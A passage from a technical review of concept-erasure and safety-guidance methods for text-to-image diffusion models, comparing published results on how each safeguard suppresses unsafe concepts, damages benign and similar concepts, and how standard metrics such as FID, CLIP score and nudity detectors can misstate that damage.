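| SLD with CASG | 10.2% | 52.00 | 29.36 |
| SLD Max | 12.7% | 52.11 | 29.22 |
| RECE | 21.5% | 67.35 | 27.67 |
| UCE | 26.7% | 77.41 | 29.12 |

ESD changes images least but barely reduces harm, so its good COCO scores are little reason to prefer it. UCE and RECE reduce harm but change images most. Several other safeguards reduce harm more than UCE and RECE while changing images less, so changing benign images more doesn't necessarily lead to more suppression. When Xiang and colleagues repeated the test with a guidance scale of 10 instead of 7.5, the ranking by FID stayed the same.

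The table has no single-target results, but it does compare SLD using the combined text with SLD using CASG, which picks one category at each step. The FID is almost the same in both cases. At this setting, the damage SLD does to benign images therefore seems to depend on how strongly it is applied, and very little on how many categories the unsafe text describes.

UCE may be more sensitive to list length. Its FID was 63.30 in Choi and colleagues' tests with nudity alone, close to SLD Max's 62.59, but it was 25 points worse than SLD Max in Xiang and colleagues' tests with the full list. This is only a hint, because the two studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion and different settings, but a calculation with embeddings gives a reason to expect UCE to be more sensitive.

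### Why a longer list affects unrelated prompts

Every erased target has to fit into the same weight matrices that serve benign prompts. Suppose each target contributes one embedding of 768 numbers. A joint closed-form edit for $k$ targets can then change the output along at most $k$ directions in the embedding space, and any benign embedding with a component along those directions changes too. For a random embedding, the share of its length that lies within them is typically

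$$\sqrt{k/768}$$

A longer list exposes more of every benign embedding to the edit, even when all the targets are unrelated. The exposed share is 3.6% for one target, 9.5% for seven and 36% for a hundred.

Real embeddings are far from random. Prompts about people have a lot in common, so these figures greatly understate how much an edit for a celebrity overlaps with an ordinary portrait. UCE's list of protected concepts covers only those concepts and others close to them, and adding targets makes it harder to keep even their outputs unchanged.

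Training has a similar problem. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most erasure methods could handle fewer than five concepts at once. Training on one target after another made a model forget what it had learned earlier, and training on all of them together made the targets interfere. They gave MACE separate adapters to avoid these problems. When they extended erasure to 100 celebrities, MACE outperformed earlier methods on an overall score for erasing ability. That score doesn't show how much of the remaining error falls on benign prompts, and a list of celebrities is much more uniform than a list of harms.

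### Dozens of targets from different domains

In January 2026, Tu and colleagues tested MACE and their own SuPLoRA on mixed lists. They measured how often a classifier still recognised 100 retained objects and 100 retained celebrities. Before any erasure, the average rates over all selected concepts were about 97% for objects and 87% for celebrities.

| Targets erased jointly | MACE, retained objects | MACE, retained celebrities | SuPLoRA, retained objects | SuPLoRA, retained celebrities |
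|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | 92.9% | 83.9% | 93.4% | 84.6% |
| 10 objects and 10 celebrities | 81.3% | 81.6% | 87.0% | 81.6% |
| 20 objects | 79.9% | 81.0% | 82.5% | 83.3% |
| 20 objects and 20 celebrities | 59.1% | 76.6% | 73.9% | 82.0% |
| 30 objects, 30 celebrities and 4 pornographic concepts | 50.6% | 78.5% | 65.0% | 83.4% |

MACE badly degraded images of retained objects, and with 64 targets the classifier recognised only about half of these objects. Images of retained celebrities degraded much less, even with 30 other celebrities on the target list.

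Erasing celebrities made the model worse at drawing objects, which Tu and colleagues describe as interference between domains, but their figures suggest that mixing domains did no special harm. At 20 targets, MACE's damage depended on the total number of targets and hardly at all on what they were. Starting from ten erased objects, MACE lost 11.6 points on retained objects when ten celebrities were added and 13.0 when ten more objects were added instead. The pattern for retained celebrities is similar, with losses of 2.3 and 2.9 points.

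SuPLoRA, by contrast, lost 6.4 points on retained objects when ten celebrities were added to the erasure list, and 10.9 when ten objects were added. Its protection seems to keep more of the damage within the domain of the erased concepts, although the loss still grows with the list.

MACE's FID on COCO does not reflect this loss. It stayed between 18.05 and 18.75 throughout and was lowest with 40 targets, but the CLIP score fell steadily from 31.81 to 30.04. Tu and colleagues chose the 10,000 captions least similar to the targets, so their COCO test was the one least likely to reveal the loss.

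### A hundred edits, one after another

An operator may not have the whole list at the start, since complaints and legal requests arrive over time. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation by erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 100 successive edits. A recognition program then checked for the erased celebrities and for 100 retained ones. FID again measures the distance from the unedited model's images, here on 1,000 unrelated COCO captions.

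| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised | COCO FID | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 70.6% | – | 26.52 |
| ESD | 23.0% | 12.9% | 61.5 | 21.96 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 241.4 | 13.15 |
| RECE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 616.5 | 16.28 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 107.2 | 22.14 |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0% | 0.3% | 47.5 | 25.26 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 46.2 | 26.24 |

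UCE and RECE erased every celebrity on the list, but they also erased all the celebrities they were supposed to preserve. Their CLIP scores show that they had also largely stopped following ordinary prompts. In Wu and colleagues' examples, the older methods returned noise for a Tom Cruise prompt that should have produced a generic portrait.

Sculpting Memory, a method designed for repeated erasure, has an FID nearly as good as that of CEASE, Wu and colleagues' method, but the recognition program identified hardly any of the retained celebrities in its images. SPEED, a closed-form method that restricts its edits to directions that barely affect the protected concepts, kept more than half of the retained celebrities recognisable but changed unrelated scenes a great deal.

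Whether targets are erased jointly or in sequence seems to matter, as well as how many there are. When Tu and colleagues used UCE to erase their 64 targets jointly, the classifier still recognised 73.6% of the retained celebrities. The two tests differ in several ways, but differences in set-up alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 73.6% and zero.

### How successive edits add up

A joint edit balances all the targets against the protected concepts in one calculation. When edits are made in sequence, each calculation starts from the weights left by the previous edit and limits only the change from those weights. Nothing keeps the model close to its original weights, so small errors can build up.

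Wu and colleagues work this out for the matrix that produces the value vectors. If each target is a single token, edit $i$ changes the matrix by $\alpha_i\beta_i^\top$. The vector $\beta_i$ determines how strongly an embedding triggers the edit, and $\alpha_i$ is the direction in which the output then moves. After $N$ edits, the output for an unrelated embedding $c$ has moved by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\beta_i \cdot c)\,\alpha_i$$

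and the squared length of that movement is

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} (\beta_i \cdot c)\,(\alpha_i \cdot \alpha_j)\,(\beta_j \cdot c)$$

The double sum has $N$ terms in which an edit meets itself and $N(N-1)$ in which it meets another edit. Suppose each of 100 edits moves an unrelated output by 1% of its length. If all the movements point the same way, they add up to 100%. If they are at right angles to one another, the total is only $\sqrt{100}$, or 10%. The damage per edit is the same in both cases, and the overlap between edits makes a tenfold difference. (Movements in opposite directions would partly cancel.)

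Wu and colleagues identify two reasons why the movements tend to reinforce each other. Every celebrity edit uses the same replacement, "a person", and many benign prompts contain something of that concept, so a single prompt can trigger all 100 edits at once. The edits also push outputs in similar directions, because each one turns a specific face into the same generic face.

CEASE adds a constraint for each of these causes. It adds the replacement to the concepts that an edit must leave unchanged, so that $\beta_i$ is at right angles to the embedding of "a person". It also sums the earlier edits, finds the main directions in which they move outputs, and removes those directions from the new edit when the earlier edits would noticeably affect the current target. CEASE needs no training. Its FID stayed roughly level from the 10th edit to the 100th.

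The second constraint leaves each new edit with fewer directions to work in. This may explain why CEASE left 3.5% of the erased celebrities recognisable while UCE and RECE left none, though those two methods reached zero because their models collapsed.

### Number, breadth or method

How much ordinary generation suffers depends most on the method. On the same 64 targets, Tu and colleagues found that the classifier still recognised 0% of retained objects after Forget-Me-Not, 7.6% after one version of ESD, 47.9% after UCE and 65.0% after SuPLoRA. Forget-Me-Not and ESD were designed for single concepts, and Tu and colleagues extended them by picking a random target at each training step.

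The damage ESD does to ordinary generation can vary widely when it is trained on many targets. Xiang and colleagues trained ESD with the 20 keywords as erase prompts, and it changed benign images less than any other safeguard in their comparison while leaving the harmful rate almost unchanged. After Tu and colleagues trained ESD on their 64 targets, a classifier recognised only 0.5% of the retained celebrities. Both groups adjusted the layers outside cross-attention, but the amount of training may have differed, so this isn't a clean comparison.

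Methods differ partly because some explicitly protect benign content. Tu and colleagues removed parts of SuPLoRA one after another and measured the average recognition rate for retained objects and celebrities. Training a separate adapter for every target instead of one per group lowered the rate only from 72.9% to 72.5%. Also switching to ordinary adapters lowered it to 67.8%. Dropping the training loss that preserves the rest of each picture lowered it further to 60.5%, while erasure became slightly more complete. Grouping related targets mainly saved storage, while the adapter design and preservation loss accounted for most of the benefit to retained concepts.

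For a given method, ordinary generation usually suffers more as the list grows. This happens with CRG, MACE and SuPLoRA, while OPSD-Erase is the main exception, at least up to ten targets. There is weaker evidence that broad categories do more damage than narrow ones, apart from the length of the list. MACE lost about as much from erasing 20 objects as from erasing ten objects and ten celebrities. OPSD-Erase scored 4.8 points lower on GenEval with seven unsafe categories than with ten objects, which is consistent with an effect of breadth, but the gap is close to the variation between its other runs.

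The tests with 100 targets used celebrities, artistic styles and particular objects or characters, whereas the lists of unsafe concepts had at most seven categories. A category such as hate or self-harm covers many more kinds of picture than one celebrity does, so CEASE's stable scores over 100 edits are good evidence about removing 100 faces but much weaker evidence about removing even a dozen broad harms.

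## What the standard scores for ordinary prompts can and cannot show

Most figures for collateral damage are FIDs and average CLIP scores for images generated from COCO captions. These scores are easy to compute, need no human graders and are enough to identify a badly broken model, but they are much less informative about a safeguard that works well most of the time.

### Benches, horses and barns

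To show that their method leaves ordinary images alone, Xiang and colleagues present a wooden bench beside a street, a horse looking out of a barn and a red building with a pointed roof. Most COCO captions describe similar scenes, far from any concept the method is meant to suppress. The benign prompts most at risk are closer to those concepts, such as a diagram for a leaflet on breast cancer, a life-drawing exercise or a news illustration of a bombed street. A gated steering method could ruin the images for all of these prompts and still get near-perfect COCO scores, provided it left the everyday scenes unchanged.

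Adding a few borderline prompts to the set wouldn't help much, because the scores are averages. If 1% of the prompts are borderline and the safeguard lowers the CLIP score of each by 10 points, enough to make the picture almost unrelated to its prompt, the average falls by only 0.1. That drop would go unnoticed, since SAFREE lowered the average by 0.4 on COCO captions alone in the tests in *Decoupled Safety Control*. Borderline prompts therefore need their own test set and score.

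Some material for testing harmless prompts close to the unsafe concepts already exists. OVERT's benign prompts cover sensitive subjects, although its developers used them mainly to count refusals. The grading instructions that Kil and colleagues wrote for a vision-language model list harmless scenes close to each target concept, such as routine medical care, a museum display of weapons, a licensed pharmacy and a historical image that shows a hate symbol without endorsing it. Researchers could turn each scene into a prompt and check whether the model still draws it with the safeguard on.

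The choice of comparison model also matters. Xiang and colleagues conclude that CASG causes "negligible content shift" on benign prompts, but they compare it with the safeguards it builds on. One of these, SLD, had already lowered the CLIP score by 2.2 points, so finding no further damage does not show that ordinary images are left intact.

### Three FIDs for one safeguard

Three papers from 2026 used different settings and report very different FIDs for SLD on COCO. Xiang and colleagues report 52.11, *Decoupled Safety Control* reports 36.47, and Kil and colleagues report 18.46.

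| FID of SLD | FID without a safeguard | Reference images | Images | Stable Diffusion | SLD setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.11 | – | Probably the unguarded model's own | 1,000 | 1.5 | Max |
| 36.47 | 25.04 | Probably COCO photographs | 10,000 | 1.4 | Not stated |
| 18.46 | – | The unguarded model's own | Not stated | 1.4 | Max |

FID is computed as

$$\text{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(S_1 + S_2 - 2(S_1 S_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

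where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average features of the two sets of images. The covariance matrices $S_1$ and $S_2$ record how the features vary, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

A set of images has an FID of zero against itself, so the unguarded score of 25.04 means the reference in the second row cannot be the unguarded model's own images. Against photographs, SLD's 36.47 includes the distance the unguarded model already had, which SLD raised by 11.43. In the other two rows, the whole score reflects change caused by the safeguard, along with sampling error. Schramowski and colleagues' own figure for SLD at Max, 18.76, is close to 18.46 only by accident. Their unguarded model already scored 14.43, so the two figures measure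 different things.

Neither the reference images nor the SLD setting can explain why one FID, 52.11, is nearly three times the other, 18.46, since both papers apparently compared against the unguarded model's images and both ran SLD at Max. Xiang and colleagues' longer target list is an unlikely cause, because Choi and colleagues measured 62.59 for SLD at Max with nudity as the only target. The guidance scale matters little, since raising it from 7.5 to 10 increased Xiang and colleagues' FID only to 53.32. The number of images is the most likely remaining explanation, although a different version of the feature network could also change the scale of the scores.

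Small samples inflate FID because the formula squares random differences between the two sets, so they can't cancel out. The usual recognition network produces 2,048 features, but 1,000 images can vary in at most 999 independent directions. Two samples from the same model will vary in partly different directions, so their covariance matrices will differ, which raises the FID. Starting both models from the same noise reduces the problem because each image then resembles its counterpart in the other set.

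Sample size affects FID even when the samples are large. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports FID on the first 10,000 COCO images and on all 30,000. With the paper's add-on applied in both cases, SAFREE scored 20.95 on the smaller set and 17.14 on the larger one, while SLD scored 32.68 and 26.54. The gap between the two safeguards also shrank, from 11.7 points to 9.4, so subtracting a constant won't make results from different sample sizes comparable.

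### How a safeguard can seem to improve the model

With the add-on, SAFREE had a better FID than the unguarded model (20.95 compared with 25.04). *Decoupled Safety Control* treats its low FID scores as evidence that the method preserves benign generation. But the CLIP score fell from 31.38 to 30.36, so the images resembled photographs more but matched their prompts less.

A safeguard can give a lower (better) FID even if it changes every image. Suppose FID measured a single feature, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the photographs, and the unguarded model's images had the same average but a standard deviation of 0.7. The FID would be $(1-0.7)^2 = 0.09$. If a safeguard raised the standard deviation to 0.8, the FID would drop to 0.04, although every image may have changed. Guidance may link the two scores here, since a safeguard that happens to weaken it could improve FID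 by increasing variety and also lower the CLIP score.

FID also does not depend on which image belongs to which caption, so shuffling all 10,000 images among the captions would leave it unchanged. Measuring FID against the unguarded model's images rather than photographs prevents a safeguard from improving its score by making images more like photographs. However, this version penalizes harmless changes of background and can still miss images that have swapped prompts.

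The CLIP score would reveal the shuffled captions because it measures how well each image matches its own prompt. However, it is more sensitive to the general subject than to details, so a picture of three dogs can score about as well as one of the two dogs the user asked for.

### GenEval, DPG and preference scores

GenEval uses short prompts that ask for particular objects, numbers, colours and positions, and an object detector checks whether the picture matches the prompt. Each prompt has a right answer, so a drop in the score is easy to interpret. DPG uses long prompts with many details, and a vision-language model answers questions about whether each detail appears. The collapse of Z-Image under the ESD-style edit was obvious in GenEval but barely showed in DPG, so researchers need more than one such test.

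Preference scores also measure how an image looks. They come from models trained on people's choices between two images for the same prompt, so they can be lower for images with distorted hands or muddy colours, which GenEval does not measure. They can also be higher for a more attractive picture that leaves out part of the prompt.

A preference score can be misleading on unsafe prompts. MJ-Bench, a test of automatic judges, includes 672 pairs in which one image is safer than the other. Kil and colleagues reproduce results in which the preference model PickScore scored the safer image higher in only 42.2% of these pairs, excluding ties. An operator who tuned a safeguard to maximise that score on unsafe prompts might bring back the concepts it was meant to suppress.

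None of these tests solves the problem with COCO, because their prompts also consist mostly of ordinary objects and scenes.

### Detectors that pass a ruined image

Researchers usually measure image quality on benign prompts and safety on harmful ones. Kil and colleagues point out that this leaves image quality on harmful prompts unmeasured. A method that keeps its COCO scores but produces noise whenever a prompt mentions a target concept can therefore score very well on both measures. In their examples, strong guidance destroyed the picture, and NudeNet labelled the resulting noise safe because it found no body parts.

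Their measurements show how much this can distort a comparison. They graded the same images with both a standard detector and their vision-language model. The first four rows use the adversarial nudity set Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts), with NudeNet as the detector. The last three use 60 self-harm prompts from I2P, with Q16 as the detector.

| Test and safeguard | Flagged by detector | Safe or partial | Fully harmful | Off-topic |
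|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, none | 63.3% | 45.6% | 50.6% | 3.8% |
| Nudity, RECE | 8.9% | 54.4% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| Nudity, SAFREE | 8.9% | 83.5% | 11.4% | 5.1% |
| Nudity, EBSG | 11.4% | 96.2% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Self-harm, none | 81.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 1.7% |
| Self-harm, SLD Max | 13.3% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 86.7% |
| Self-harm, EBSG | 55.0% | 58.3% | 28.3% | 13.3% |

RECE scores level with SAFREE on NudeNet, but nearly half of RECE's images contain no person. On self-harm, SLD looks four times as safe as EBSG by Q16, although only 5% of SLD's images are both on topic and free of clear self-harm. SLD does produce fewer fully harmful images, so Q16 isn't simply wrong, but it doesn't measure whether images are on topic, which an operator also needs to know.

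Detectors also flag safe images, as NudeNet does with swimwear and sports clothing. NudeNet's results also depend on the threshold. Xiang and colleagues flagged an image at a probability above 0.5, *Decoupled Safety Control* at 0.6 and Kil and colleagues at 0.8.

These errors also affect some safeguards more than others. For *Decoupled Safety Control*, five doctoral students graded 1,000 images from each of four safeguards without knowing which safeguard had produced them. They judged 44.1% of the images from SLD with Safety-Guided Flow, a rival add-on, to be unsafe, while NudeNet flagged only 29.7%. For SLD with the paper's own add-on, the students' rate was 15.3% and NudeNet's was 16.9%. NudeNet therefore understated the difference between the two add-ons by more than half. Human graders would also miss collapse if asked only whether a picture is unsafe, since they would pass an image of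 pure noise.

### A rating with four answers

In Kil and colleagues' tests, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B labels each image safe, partial, full or not relevant. The written instructions for each harm include examples. For violence, a calm soldier is safe, an unused weapon is partial, and a gun aimed at someone is full. An image with no person, weapon, injury or conflict is not relevant.

To check the labels, 20 volunteers sorted 400 images from the unguarded model, SAFREE and EBSG. Kil and colleagues kept the 328 images with at least three votes and compared the majority's label with the labelling model's. They emphasise the agreement after merging "safe" and "partial", which is much higher than the agreement on all four labels.

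| Harm | Agreement on four labels | Agreement with safe and partial merged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 83.7% | 93.0% |
| Violence | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Illegal activity | 60.5% | 88.4% |
| Self-harm | 61.5% | 82.1% |
| Disturbing images | 61.5% | 82.1% |
| Hate | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| Shocking images | 52.4% | 76.2% |
| Harassment | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| All | 62.2% | 82.6% |

Each harm has only about 40 images, so the true figure for harassment, measured at 70.0%, could plausibly be between 55% and 85%. But the gap between harassment and sexual content is too large to be chance, and it is consistent with harassment being hard to judge from a picture alone.

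The model's mistakes mostly overstate harm. It labelled 85 images "full", but the volunteers agreed on only 32 of them and labelled 51 of the rest "safe" or "partial". Overall, the model rated 26% of the images fully harmful, while the volunteers rated 10% that way. The fully harmful rates in Kil and colleagues' other tests are therefore probably too high. Comparisons between safeguards would still hold if the error affected them all equally, but the published agreement figures combine the safeguards, so they don't show whether it did.

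The model is far more reliable on "not relevant", the label that binary detectors lack. The volunteers confirmed all 79 of the model's "not relevant" labels, and the model missed only four images that they had given that label. This is strong evidence that it can stop off-topic images from being counted as safe.

A "not relevant" label doesn't always mean collapse, however. In a separate test, Kil and colleagues inspected every image with that label and found coherent pictures that didn't match the request. Some may be successes, because EBSG's substitutes for blood include "clean scene" and "empty room", and the instructions for labelling violence would class an empty room as not relevant.

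The "safe" label has the reverse problem, because it doesn't measure whether the image matches the rest of the prompt. Kil and colleagues warn that a request for a nude woman on a sunny beach can produce a generic picture of a clothed person there. That image would count as a success even if the details of the scene had disappeared.

### Is "partial" safe?

The safety rate counts "partial" as a success, and that label means different things for different harms. For self-harm, it covers a sad figure alone in the dark or a pill bottle with nobody nearby, which many services would allow. For nudity, it covers swimwear and lingerie, but also a topless person wearing bottoms. The nudity instructions are inconsistent here, since they also list fully exposed breasts under "full". The model is instructed to choose the lower label when in doubt.

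Counting only "safe" images changes some of the results considerably. The P4D rows cover 151 adversarial prompts for nudity.

| Test and safeguard | Safe or partial | Safe only |
|---|---|---|
| P4D, ESD | 64.9% | 14.6% |
| P4D, SLD Max | 67.5% | 33.8% |
| P4D, RECE | 70.2% | 55.6% |
| P4D, SAFREE | 70.9% | 41.1% |
| P4D, EBSG | 97.4% | 92.1% |
| Self-harm, none | 43.3% | 11.7% |
| Self-harm, EBSG | 58.3% | 10.0% |

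The first four safeguards are within six points of one another on the merged measure but spread over 41 points on the strict one. The merged figures would therefore be of little use to a service that bans toplessness. On self-harm, EBSG's advantage over the unguarded model disappears under the strict count, though that count is arguably too harsh because it treats sadness as a failure. Averaged over the seven I2P categories, however, 57.4% of EBSG's images are strictly safe, compared with 18.3% of the unguarded model's.

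Merging the labels is reasonable for some harms and wrong for others. Researchers should publish all four rates for each target and let operators set their own limit.

### Measures that belong together

A fair test of a safeguard against several unsafe concepts needs several sets of prompts, all run at the same settings and with every concept targeted.

| Prompts | What to find out | Suitable measure |
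|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, reported separately for each target | Whether the target appears and the rest of the request survives | Four-way rating, plus a check of the harmless details |
| Everyday prompts | Whether images still follow the prompt and look good | GenEval or DPG, and a preference score |
| Borderline benign prompts for each target | Whether users can still get medical, artistic or news images | Share of images that show what the prompt asks for |
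| Concepts that resemble the targets | Whether they survive the intervention | Recognition rate |
| All benign prompts | How often and how much the safeguard changes an image | Paired images from the same seed |

The seed fixes the random numbers that the sampler uses, so if the guarded and unguarded models start from the same seed and prompt, any difference between their images comes from the safeguard. Some samplers, including the one in *Decoupled Safety Control*, add fresh noise at every step, and that noise has to match too. For a gated steering method, the share of pairs that differ directly measures false alarms. Erasure may alter every image slightly, so a grader has to decide whether the new image still matches the prompt in cases where the old one did, as *InGuard* does in its measure of benign disturbance. A second unguarded image from another seed shows how much variation is normal.

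Pairing also makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose the unguarded model gets 200 of 1,000 benign prompts wrong and the guarded model gets 230 wrong. Treated as separate samples, the two rates differ by only 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If the pairs show that the safeguard spoiled 40 images and repaired 10, the same difference is 4.2 standard errors. Researchers can then check whether the 40 spoiled images are scattered at random or nearly all medical.

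## Damage to concepts that resemble the targets

When a safeguard damages images from benign prompts, the affected prompts tend to involve concepts similar to the target. An edit acts on embeddings, and similar words have similar embeddings, so a change large enough to remove "cat" also affects "tiger". The network probably also uses much the same weights to generate fur, ears and whiskers for both animals, so training that ruins these features for one can ruin them for the other.

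These two causes are hard to separate because CLIP's text embeddings partly reflect appearance, so things that look alike can have similar embeddings even when their names have unrelated meanings. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, erased the yellow cartoon character Pikachu from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then prompted it for bananas. The original model produced a recognisable banana in 8 of 10 images, compared with 2 after erasure with ESD and 4 after erasure with MACE. Some of MACE's bananas were the wrong colour.

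### Koalas and tree kangaroos

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built EraseBench, a test with more than 100 concepts in four groups:

- **Look-alike objects**, such as a cat with a tiger, cheetah, lynx and panther.
- **Artists with similar styles**, such as Edgar Degas with Mary Cassatt.
- **Members of one family**, such as a goldfish with a guppy and a clownfish. The benchmark calls this group "subset-superset", although most of its entries are siblings.
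- **Things that go together**, such as a lock and a key.

Many of the related concepts came from a language model, and people removed those that image generators could not draw reliably. Amara and colleagues then erased one target at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used CLIP to check whether the model could still draw the related concepts. They tested five methods, including Receler, which adds small trained layers after cross-attention, and AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against adversarial prompts. The table gives the share of images in which CLIP recognised the requested concept.

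| Method | Erased object | Its look-alikes | Artists with similar styles | Things that go together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

UCE preserves look-alikes but often fails to remove the object. The other four methods differ widely in how well they erase the object, yet all of them leave look-alikes recognisable about 65% of the time, so stronger erasure doesn't always do more damage. Stronger erasure does seem to be more damaging for artists, where AdvUnlearn and Receler do the most harm. Recognition of family members also fell sharply, from 92.1% to 66.9% with MACE and to 36.7% with Receler.

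In one example, Amara and colleagues erased "koala" from image models. The edited models could no longer draw a tree kangaroo accurately, although a prompt for one would not normally mention koalas.

Recognition rates understate the damage, because an animal can be recognisable and still have misplaced legs. Amara and colleagues also scored images for freedom from visible distortions, using a model trained on human feedback. When they erased "cat", this score fell from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, 73.5 with MACE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn. UCE's images of similar concepts are therefore easier to recognise but no less distorted. In a survey, 11 people compared 50 pairs of images of retained concepts and generally preferred the original model's images to UCE's for quality and lack of distortion.

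Erasing several concepts together did not necessarily increase the damage to similar concepts. The average distortion score for look-alike objects was 71.9 with one target and 71.4 when the list also included unrelated concepts. It rose to 78.3 when the additions were other names for the same target, such as "kitten" for "cat". Adding unrelated targets may therefore do little further harm to concepts that resemble the first target, but it may damage concepts that resemble the added ones.

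### Broader categories, narrower kinds and stray attributes

A target also belongs to broader categories and includes narrower kinds. If an operator erases "car", the model should also stop producing red cars but still produce buses. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested this with 79 everyday objects. They made 64 prompts for each object by combining it with sizes, colours and materials, from "car" to "small red wooden car".

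Erasing "car" did not stop the model from drawing a red car, and erasing "red car" made it worse at drawing red buses. The text encoder gives "car" a somewhat different embedding when "red" precedes it, so an edit that targets "car" may not affect "red car". An edit that targets "red car" can also affect other phrases with the same colour and a similar object.

Across six erasure methods, concepts targeted for erasure still appeared in 23–34% of images, while concepts meant to be kept appeared in only 53–67%. Both rates were about 92% before erasure. Erasure damaged retained concepts more when their embeddings were closer to the target's and when fewer attributes separated their prompts from the target's.

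Erasure was easiest to evade when the target was broad. After "vehicle" was erased, the models still drew cars and bicycles. In 7 of 11 broad categories, narrower kinds were still recognisable as members of the category more than 80% of the time with every method. Most lists of unsafe concepts use broad words such as "violence", so an operator can't assume that erasing "violence" removes every kind of violent scene.

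Attributes can also move to the wrong object. When Saha and colleagues erased "bench" and asked for a wooden bench and a bird, the model drew a wooden bird. In the attention maps, "wooden" had shifted to the bird. For prompts of this form, CLIP detected the attribute on the retained object in 35.0% of images before erasure and 52–61% afterwards. If "knife" were erased, a prompt for a bloodstained knife beside a towel might similarly produce a bloodstained towel.

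Saha and colleagues also tried erasing a target together with all its variants, such as "red couch" and "large couch". Erasing them one by one suppressed the target better than erasing them all at once. The models still drew couches and teddy bears after all 63 variants were erased at once. After one-by-one erasure, no model drew a teddy bear, although RECE and MACE still produced something like a couch.

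This comparison measures only how completely the target disappears. In Wu and colleagues' tests, long runs of UCE and RECE edits also destroyed concepts that were meant to be kept, so part of the gain from sequential erasure could come from general damage to the model.

### The hundred nearest words

Moon and colleagues measured "pinpoint-ness", their term for how precisely a method removes a target without harming similar concepts. For each target, they took the 100 words with the highest CLIP similarity to it from WordNet, a large database of English words. They generated 10 images for each word and counted how many showed what the word names.

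Moon and colleagues' benchmark covers 33 targets, including three unsafe ones (nudity, violence and disturbing content). They suppressed these three together, so this tests a short target list. They removed celebrities, artistic styles and characters such as Snoopy one at a time. The table compares results for the unsafe targets and the characters. CA trains the model to draw a substitute for the target, and Selective Amnesia adapts a technique that preserves a network's old knowledge while it learns something new.

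| Method | Harmful rate, three unsafe targets | Nearest words drawn, unsafe targets | Nearest words drawn, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 60.9% | 57.8% |
| SLD Medium | 33.9% | 54.1% | 52.5% |
| CA | 43.8% | 45.3% | 55.2% |
| ESD | 34.3% | 12.4% | 32.9% |
| UCE | 60.3% | 57.1% | 50.3% |
| Selective Amnesia | 32.7% | 9.7% | 19.9% |
| Receler | 27.2% | 32.7% | 37.1% |
| MACE | 34.4% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

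SLD, ESD and MACE suppress the unsafe targets about equally well, but SLD draws the words closest to the targets four times as often as ESD or MACE. This is strong evidence that, at least at these settings, steering (SLD) can preserve nearby concepts better than some forms of erasure (ESD and MACE). But none of the three suppresses the targets well, and a stronger SLD setting would probably damage nearby concepts more.

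Before ESD erased the unsafe targets, the model drew a baby in 10 out of 10 images and a doll in 10 out of 10. Afterwards it drew neither in any image. It also lost the ability to draw "machine", which has little to do with nudity or violence, so the damage extended well beyond concepts that resemble the targets. MACE also caused broad damage, and its preference score on ordinary COCO prompts fell from 0.17 to −1.40. Receler's damage was more clearly local. It lost nearly half of its ability to draw the words closest to the targets, but its COCO score fell only to −0.07.

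### Close neighbours and distant ones

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) is a benchmark that can show whether erasing a concept damages close neighbours more than distant ones, which a list of nearest words can't show by itself. It has 206 targets, and for most of them it tests the five most similar concepts, as chosen by ChatGPT, and random concepts from the same domain. For the seven I2P categories, the similar concepts are harmless look-alikes and the random ones are everyday objects. The researchers erased each category separately.

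| Method | Objects: random | Objects: similar | Harms: target absent when named | Harms: random | Harms: harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 94.5% | 47.1% | 95.1% | 63.1% |
| CA | 94.4% | 94.2% | 59.5% | 95.6% | 58.6% |
| UCE | 93.4% | 86.0% | 62.4% | 93.0% | 61.9% |
| MACE | 91.6% | 79.4% | 81.4% | 95.3% | 57.0% |
| ESD | 87.8% | 74.6% | 80.5% | 92.2% | 48.0% |

The original model draws objects similar to the target as well as it draws random ones. Erasure with UCE, MACE or ESD damages similar objects much more than random ones. For example, the edited models have trouble drawing a motorbike after "bicycle" is erased. CA causes almost no damage, but it barely erases objects.

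For the harm categories, MACE and ESD again damage look-alikes more than unrelated objects. These figures are less reliable because the classifiers for this domain are poorly suited to recognising a look-alike such as "intimacy", which is harmless but close to sexual content. They detect nudity, offensive content and everyday objects.

EMMA also replaces the target's name with a description. For example, it describes a dog as a loyal companion with a wagging tail. With MACE, the erased object was absent from 98.6% of images when the prompt used its name, but from only 70.5% when the prompt used a long description. An edit can therefore damage concepts that resemble its target without fully removing the target.

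### Sparing the neighbours can bring back the target

One remedy is to add the neighbours to the list of protected concepts. Amara and colleagues tried this while erasing "cat". Protecting tigers and panthers improved the images of retained animals, but distortions remained and cats gradually reappeared as the protected list grew. Protecting unrelated concepts such as houses and boats did not prevent the distortions. Their evidence consists of example images, which don't show how large the trade-off is.

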